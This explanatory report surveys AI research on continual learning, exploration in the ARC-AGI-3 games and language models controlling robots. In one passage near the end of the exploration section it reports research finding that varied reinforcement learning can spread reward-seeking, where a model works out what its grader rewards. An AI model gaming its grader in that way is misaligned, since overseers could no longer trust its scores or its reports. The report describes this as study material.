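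Patel has changed his mind little since. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he pointed out that laboratories were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would make little sense if they were close to a system that could learn such things on the job. He expected an early version of continual learning in 2026 but thought the human level might take another five to ten years. He repeated the saxophone argument in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

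Other researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered that continual learning might remain unsolved and meta-learning might fail to generalize, but thought this unlikely. Sutton, whose OaK design is meant to learn throughout its life, is far more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 podcast about the company the two founded, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, which would show that the problem can be solved.

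### Putting new knowledge into the weights

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study material. Their method, SEAL, has an inner and an outer loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model on those statements, which changes its weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
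4. The outer loop trains the model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, and training on statements the model wrote without practice raised it to 39.7%. After the model had practiced in the outer loop, training on its own statements raised the score to 47.0%, slightly higher than training on statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. So the model had learned to write better training material for itself. It did nearly as well, at 43.8%, when it trained on 200 passages together, although it had practiced with only one at a time.

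A second test used visual puzzles. The model chose how to alter the example puzzles to make more training data, and how long and how fast to train on that data. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop. But the test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model one passage after another and checked what it remembered. Its scores on earlier passages gradually declined as the updates added up. The outer loop had made the model better at learning but not at keeping what it learned, as the critics would expect. But the outer loop had only rewarded learning the current passage. They suggest penalizing the model when it gets worse at earlier passages, which would be a fairer test of whether retention can be learned.

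Two practical problems remain. Scoring one list takes 30 to 45 seconds because it means training and testing a copy of the model. Someone also has to supply questions for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model also write the instructions for making study material, but older models often failed to write usable instructions.

Other methods update weights while the system is in use. For example, an image classifier given foggy photographs can adjust its weights until it gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. This requires no correct labels, but the two matching answers can both be wrong. Many of these methods are designed to handle changed conditions, and they count as continual learning only if the system keeps the change and can use it later.

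Google has tried to build memory into the network. Its Titans design adds a small module that changes its own weights when it meets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. *Nested Learning* extends this by having some parts of the network change almost immediately and others at a range of slower speeds, so new information can go into the fast parts without overwriting the slow ones. The slow parts can also restore some of what the fast ones lose. Google tested the resulting model, Hope, on learning a new language, recognizing new categories and answering questions about new texts, and it beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

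Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." Liu wants a system that finds its own training data in new experience and works out what problem it is trying to solve, but people still prepared the data for Hope. Hope is small, with at most 1.3 billion weights. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the design would be enough for continual learning.

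### Notes, skills and memories that a machine designs

Most agents in use today write down what they learn instead of updating their weights. After a tool call fails, an agent can record what went wrong, turn the correction into a reusable procedure, or "skill", and load it the next time. People usually decide what such a memory stores and how the agent searches it. A good design for one job can be bad for another, since a chatbot should remember facts about its user while a game-playing agent needs general strategies.

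*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, a system that automates the design of memory systems for AI agents. It was presented in a talk at a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the machine learning conference ICLR. One language model, GPT-5, writes a memory system as a computer program. A much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, uses that program to store experience from a game and to draw on it when playing new levels. GPT-5 then reads the results, picks some earlier designs to build on and writes the next ones. It favors successful designs but never rules out the others, since a poor design may contain the start of a good one.

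The best of the 43 designs from 11 rounds beat the leading human-made memory systems on all four test games, which included household tasks described in text and a dungeon game. They also adapted faster when the tasks changed. This applies learning to learn directly to memory, since the outer loop, unlike SEAL's, rewards useful retention. It supports Clune's prediction that learned components will replace hand-designed ones. But GPT-5-nano did not help design its own memory, and people supplied the games, the scoring and the basic outline of a memory program. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for agents that change how they learn, for example by also rewriting the rules for updating their skills.

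### How much systems gain from experience

A high score late in a long series of tasks may only mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, published in June, therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting fresh on every problem. They measured what share of the possible improvement the memory delivered:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

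A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering these quirks helps its score. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

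The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of its earlier work in its context, had an average gain of 25.4%. Keeping everything usually worked better than letting the model write notes for itself:

| Model | Gain with the whole history | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which automatically stores and retrieves memories, matched keeping the whole history in context, at 20.2%. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. These results favor Lambert's view that systems can keep much of what they learn in a long context, but they also support Patel's complaint about summaries. The whole history usually fit because the series were only tens of problems long, but a year of work would not fit. Asawa and colleagues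 didn't test any method that updates weights.

The systems also often stuck to early mistakes, even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. With its whole history available, GPT-5.4 still carried over almost nothing useful when the task changed, so nearly all of its gain came from practice on the current version. Sonnet 4.6 with notes carried over the most, but it adapted less well to new information. In the task based on medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidental patterns misled it.

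More capable models did not reliably gain more from experience. Gemini 3 Flash, which is lighter and cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 16.4% with its whole history, while Pro gained 6.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, though the margins of error overlap. If retention improved with general ability, Pro should have gained more than Flash, and Opus more than Sonnet. Five models are too few to settle this, and all have newer successors.

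*Continual Learning Exam* tested some of those successors on 120 longer professional projects, each with five assignments that build on each other. In one, an engineer compares two versions of a computer chip's design, then diagnoses a bug, repairs it, gets the repair through a security review and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and to pass it must meet every requirement, of which there are 27 on average. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 28 projects when given feedback and a second try after a failure.

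Claude Code passed the first assignment in 86% of projects and all five in only 23%. Most of this drop comes from having to pass five assignments in a row, rather than from losing track of earlier work. Among the projects where it reached a given assignment, it passed the second 66% of the time, the third 69%, the fourth 85% and the fifth 70%. These figures may slightly overstate its ability, since it reached the later assignments only in projects that suited it.

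The exam doesn't show how much of this success came from memory, because nobody ran the same systems with their memories wiped between projects. The harness did matter, since the same six models passed an average of 28% of the assignments with Hermes-Agent and 17% with OpenClaw, though these two harnesses differ in more than how they store experience.

### What the laboratories expect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems." Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them."

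Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic so far. All the agents in the October exam had frozen weights and kept their experience in the harness. The exam classes the memory features of products such as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as mostly following rules that people set in advance. Agents have some choice about what to store, but they don't yet work out a new way of learning for each unfamiliar field.

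If a laboratory solved the problem, many copies of a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, so Patel thinks the model might become superintelligent without any further advance in its algorithms. Such a system would also be harder to check for safety. Developers now test a model before release and rely on its weights staying the same afterwards. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning, the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore." In his August predictions, Patel suggested inspecting the companies every month or quarter instead.

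## Exploring and planning in unfamiliar software environments

A system has to explore an unfamiliar program before it can learn how it works, for example by pressing a button to see what happens. Those who expect planning to follow from learning predicted that a good learner would work out such a program's rules and plan ahead, using about as few actions as a person needs. Critics predicted that a system would do this only after training on similar programs. In September 2026, a general-purpose language model did it on ARC-AGI-3, a large set of games without instructions. Outsiders don't know what the model had been trained on, so the result fits both predictions.

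### Earlier attempts

In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team presented AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. This agent trained in a simulated 3D world with billions of possible tasks, where the rules for objects change from task to task. For example, touching a black pyramid with a purple ball might turn the two into a yellow cube. AdA might have to hold a yellow cube when there is none in the room and it hasn't been told the rule.

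AdA learned in much the same way as RL², using its memory over several attempts at each task. During training, a program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA. On new, hand-written tasks, AdA tried combinations, remembered what worked and improved within a few attempts, about as fast as human players. So exploring and acting can come from learning to learn if the training tasks require them. But the new tasks had the same world, controls and kinds of rules as the training tasks.

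Language models trained on text about many worlds still explored badly. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on slot machines with several arms. On the harder machines, one of the five arms paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. The models usually settled on an arm early, and in many runs they never tried the best one again.

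This is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a learner pulls each arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest average so far. The best arm fails on its first pull 40% of the time, which gives it an average of zero. If any other arm succeeds on its first pull, which happens 87% of the time, that arm's average stays above zero. The learner therefore never returns to the best arm in at least 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, of its runs.

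Only one setup explored reliably. It combined GPT-4 with an instruction to reason step by step, a hint to explore, and an outside program that summarized the results so far. The summary mattered because GPT-4 did poorly when it had to keep track of a long list of pulls by itself.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released a much harder test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Nothing moves between turns, so the player can think for as long as it needs.

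The games avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects continue to exist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also wanted each game to be new. They considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs put together.

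The foundation says the test measures four abilities, and the game ls20 requires all of them. The player must explore to find out what the keys do, then learn what changes the symbol it carries and build a world model from this. It must set its own goal by realizing that the symbol should match another object, and plan a route that changes the symbol correctly on the way there. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

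Scores depend on the number of actions, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A preview in 2025 had shown why finishing a level isn't enough. Its winner, a small network that learned which clicks changed the screen, scored 12.58%, but according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it used nearly 256,000 actions to complete 18 levels. For each level, the score is now

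(human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level. One that takes 100 would get 1%, but the foundation stops an agent after five times the human number. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a weak score on another level. Thinking and running code don't count as actions.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matched the baseline on three levels and got stuck on the fourth would score 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%.

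### What the human baseline means

The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, each playing a game once with no preparation. It kept a game only if at least two of roughly ten people completed every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of twelve finished sp80. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

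At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026, the foundation switched to the median of the players who completed the level, because a lucky early choice in one game could set a standard that good play couldn't match. The change raised scores by only about half a point. On a hard level, which many people didn't complete, an AI that beats the baseline has therefore used fewer actions than the typical person who did.

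The comparison favors the AI in some ways. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer actions. They usually had about 20 minutes per game, while a model can use a great deal of computation on each move. But OpenAI notes that models aren't told how the test scores them either, so neither side was deliberately trying to use fewer actions.

### From under 1% to 100%

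When the benchmark launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, a hidden set of 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds of failure, two of which were misunderstandings of the game. Sometimes the models correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, and sometimes they mistook the game for one from their training.

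GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, a second harness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%. The last three rows below come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on December 4.

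| Model | Result from (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. The strongest models either failed to understand a game or understood it and played about as efficiently as a person. But the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before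 bonuses.

### Why the harness mattered

In July, OpenAI had looked into Sol's low score and found the main reason for the gap. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at about 40 screens.

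OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. The first keeps the model's private reasoning, and the second, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Losing its private reasoning had been a handicap of the kind Hanson described, where removing one obstacle improves many abilities at once.

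The provider adapter gives Astra the same two features. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

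The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. The correction is fair, but the headline goes too far. The adapter contains only an ordinary memory and no advice about the games. With the same two features, Sol scored just 38.3% on the easier public set, so most of the improvement must have come from the model.

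Harnesses designed for these games can raise scores greatly. In one early test by the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a Duke University harness whose designers had worked with a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, up from 30.16% without it. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard because they partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

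### A notation for each game

In the standard harness, Astra could choose what to write down for later turns, and it developed a shorthand for each game. In one game with parts that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the mechanisms of colors 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the player's position and direction, or which cell to click to rotate a part. Earlier models had also invented shorthand, but the foundation found Astra's more precise and compact.

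This is planning as defined at the beginning, because Astra chose several steps in advance by working out where they would lead. Its world model was even easier to see when it could write programs. In a maze game, it wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for fights and another for moving guards. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Experiments with a harness called Schema tested how much each of these activities contributes. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe how the harness makes a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything the model has seen so far, and plan inside it. *Schema*, a September 2026 paper, removed one part of the harness at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games.

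On one game level, the program of rules passed all 252 checks, but without the planning part the agent had to work out its routes by hand and needed 233 actions instead of 65. So an agent can have an accurate world model and still plan badly. An agent without the checks once assumed that it could reuse a refueling station. It continued for 42 actions after the game first contradicted its rules, then ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without checks came after such a contradiction.

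Opus 4.8 could do all of these things when the harness instructed it to. Astra didn't need those instructions, which supports the view that planning can become part of a general model's own abilities. It is less clear what in Astra's training produced these abilities.

The foundation doesn't consider Astra a general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end, unlike much of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit world models, felt vindicated by the notation. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls its robustness the key question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of whether AI can come up with new ideas, in early 2027.

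### How much practice on similar games explains

The foundation had seen an earlier benchmark become much less useful. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like those in a test, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the real test is new to the model. The foundation suspects this happened with its first two sets of puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. For instance, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' color code in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

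Developers could do the same with games. The hidden games would still be new to the model, but games of that general kind would be very familiar. The foundation made this harder by giving the hidden games mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have done well by memorizing the 25 public games. It may still have practiced on thousands of other invented games.

In the standard harness, according to *Schema*, models whose training data ended before the games' public release have scored no more than 30%. Later models may do better because they have seen the games or because they are better models, and the dates alone can't show which. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and couldn't rule out that the models recognized some of them, even with the names hidden.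 A cutoff date also applies only to what a model has read, and developers can build practice games at any time.

Teams in the foundation's competition openly prepared for the games. A small open model that played by writing and running Python won ARC Prize's mid-year round. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later system that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The system didn't train its weights on the test games, though one of the selected versions had been trained with reinforcement learning beforehand. It ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results.

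These systems used much weaker models than Astra, yet they scored higher than the 62.7% Astra achieved with the standard harness. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but good preparation can clearly make up for much of a lack of general ability, so a high score alone can't distinguish a general learner from a well-prepared one. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with practice games of this kind and once without, but only a developer could do that for a model like Astra.

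Some practice would not make the result worthless. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. But the more the practice resembled the test, the better the result fits the critics' prediction.

### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

Astra wrote down its world model, but many agents write nothing down. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that can reach enough different goals must have learned a world model.

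The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a limited number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The rules stay the same. An action may have several possible results, but their probabilities don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- People can give the agent goals with up to n steps, such as "reach A, then B". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

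Someone who only watches which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out the probability p of any result of any action. The error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 95% of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, its model's estimate of that 70% is off by at most 0.21, which is not very informative. The maximum error falls to 0.07 with 101 steps and 0.02 with 1,001 steps, so an agent that is good at longer goals must have a more accurate model.

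The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must pull the lever ten times, but first has to choose whether to aim for the door to open at most six times or more than six times. The second is more likely, at 65%, so a capable agent chooses it. If the dividing line moves from six to seven, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so the agent switches to that goal. The switch shows that the agent acts as if the door opens about seven times in ten, without anyone having to look inside the agent or ask what it believes.

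Goals that take several steps require such a model, but Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have one. For example, if a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room is cold, its behavior won't reveal how fast the room warms up.

This supports part of the case for a general learner. If training requires success at many long goals, the agent must learn to predict its environment. But the theorem assumes the agent already succeeds, so it doesn't show that a good learner will become such an agent, or how much experience it would need.

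The theorem also doesn't show whether the agent uses its model to look ahead. In principle, an agent could meet the conditions by looking up the right action for every goal and state in an enormous table. Predictions could be recovered from the table, even though the agent never made any. The theorem applies to an environment that the agent has mastered. No agent meets the conditions at the start of an ARC-AGI-3 game, because it hasn't yet found out the rules. The theorem also doesn't cover environments that hide part of their state, as many ordinary programs do.

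### Whether practice in one environment helps in another

Researchers can test transfer directly with smaller models, since they control the training. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion weights on ten kinds of task that required gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship, Wordle and slot machines. The model attempted each task many times, and they trained it to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones. To measure transfer, they trained on nine kinds of task and tested on the one left out. The model often improved there too, so it had learned something about gathering information that wasn't tied to a single game. However, all ten kinds of task were fairly short and took place in text.

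A model can also reason correctly about how to explore but fail to act on that reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied and colleagues, 2025), small Gemma 2 models calculated which slot-machine arm was worth trying next. Their reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then they chose the best arm in only 21% of cases and usually picked the one with the highest reward so far. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices and made them explore more, though still less than they should have.

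Ordinary reinforcement learning may discourage exploration, because it rewards success on the current attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gave a language model several attempts at the same task and rewarded it for all of them together, as RL² had done with a small network nine years earlier. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 11 percentage points in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop. The model also did better on harder tasks and on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. This suggests that whether exploration transfers depends on what the training rewards as well as on how many environments it includes.

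Training in more environments can also spread other habits. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, present a mathematical framework for why some behaviors spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments.

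Suppose a developer has 10,000 practice runs to train a model. If all of them take place in one game, a trick that works only in that game can earn reward in every run. If they are spread evenly over 100 games, the trick can earn reward in only 100 runs, while a habit that helps in every game can still earn it in all 10,000. Exploring before settling on a plan could be such a habit. But van der Weij and colleagues give reward-seeking as an example of one, and a model can use the strategy of working out what its grader rewards almost everywhere. A developer who adds environments to teach exploration may therefore strengthen reward-seeking too.

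## Acting in the physical world

From September 2026, general language models controlled robots with little or no physical practice, and on some tests they beat models built to control robots, though they were still very bad at some ordinary chores. Critics of the general-learner view had expected that a model that had learned from text and code would need nearly as much physical practice as earlier robots did. Their reason was that in an ARC-AGI-3 game, nothing moves while the player thinks and a mistake adds only a few extra actions, while a robot carrying a full cup has to keep its hand steady as it decides where to go and can't undo a spill.

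### Why physical practice is harder

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, describes four obstacles that software agents mostly avoid.

A robot's sensors are noisy and capture only part of what happened, so it may not detect whether it succeeded. Suppose it plugs in a cable correctly in 2 of its first 100 attempts, and its success detector is right 95% of the time. The detector will probably recognize both successes, but it will also count about 5 of the 98 failures as successes. If the robot learns from the attempts counted as successes, about 5 of those 7 will be failures.

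The physical world also keeps changing while a system decides what to do. In the Anthropic study *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (July 2026) estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands per second. Language models issued one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds when they answered without reasoning first, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, because many tests would otherwise have measured only the models' speed.

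Physical trials take time and labor too. The robotics company XDOF can run 480 trials a day on six workstations, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). That is a lot for real robots, but to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 40% to 50%, XDOF would need nearly 400 trials with each version, or more than a day and a half of work for the whole laboratory. A software agent can run that many trials in parallel and start each one from the same saved state.

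The remaining obstacle is that a robot can break its own hand or injure someone, and restoring a saved copy of its software will not undo the damage. Developers therefore restrict what a robot may try, which limits what it can learn.

### Demonstrations, simulation and practice

Many robots learn by imitation. A human operator guides the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings, as a robot-challenge designer explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The model learns to predict the operator's next movement from camera images. But a small error can take the robot into a position the operator was never in, where the recordings are little help, so the next error is likely to be bigger. Developers can reduce this problem by also recording operators as they recover from mistakes.

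A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns this way from many tasks at once. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

Robots can practice much faster in simulation than in the real world. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the robot maker Figure trained a walking policy on thousands of virtual humanoids. Each had slightly different physical properties, and the training included varied ground, slips, trips and shoves. The simulation produced years of experience in a few hours, and the policy then worked on the real robot without further tuning. This resembles training in many mazes, because the real robot is one more variation on bodies the network has already controlled. The method depends on a good simulator, though, and simulators only approximate contact between objects.

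Robots can also practice the real task using reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from human demonstrations, and a person corrects the robot as it practices. Its developers reported near-perfect success on precise tasks, such as assembling parts, after one to two and a half hours of training. That is fast, but each task needed separate training with a person present.

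### Language models as robot controllers

Previously, language models gave robots instructions, and a separate policy moved the arms. Berman and colleagues gave several models different amounts of control and found that the same model could look strong or weak depending on how much it controlled. No model could make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor by writing a controller for its joints. On simulated kitchen tasks, the best model succeeded only 5.5% of the time when it directed the arm's movements itself. Models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action (VLA) model, although the combination usually did worse than the VLA alone.

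In tests on two simple control tasks, balancing a pendulum and playing a new pinball-like game, most newer models did no better than older ones on the first try but improved much more on later tries. So the newer models had mostly become better at learning from failed attempts, as the general-learner view predicts.

机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra looked at the camera images and chose where the gripper should go. Standard inverse kinematics software then calculated the angle of each joint. When Astra had to send 50 commands per second to make a four-legged robot walk, it was too slow and kept going for only five seconds.

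Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra copied the task with a robot arm on the first attempt. Xiao calls this physical in-context learning. Engineers would normally have collected hundreds of demonstrations to teach a robot a new task, but one success on video does not show how often the method works.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

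*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on November 25, is the most systematic test of this kind. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, and started every one from the same saved files. To do well, a model had to learn from a little practice, write down what mattered and apply it somewhere new.

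GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal. Every model succeeded in all of its walking episodes. On the other six tasks, which included chess, pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

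Nearly all the models failed at loading the dishwasher and the washing machine. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine and left it there. Five practice episodes were enough for the piano, where the model has to work out the right keys and press them accurately, but did not help with cloth, which changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

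The models acted by writing and running code, which Artificial Analysis describes as directly controlling the robot. At the speeds Berman and colleagues measured, a language model couldn't have kept the robot balanced in real time, so either a faster program coordinated the joints during each step or the simulation waited while the model generated its output. The perfect walking record is therefore good evidence that the models could navigate to a goal, but much weaker evidence that any of them had learned to keep the robot balanced.

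### Results on real robots

XDOF's Ember-0 test uses real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. In the same month, the same model could handle cloth with two real arms but not with a simulated humanoid, so the laundry result can't mean that language models in general are unable to handle cloth.

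Progress has been fast across the field. The evaluation company Playground tracks five robot benchmarks and counts a task as nearly solved if the best policy completes it at least 80% of the time. The share of nearly solved tasks rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

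Companies that build dedicated robot models have also made progress. On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far. Its best-known result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 achieved a 96% success rate. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

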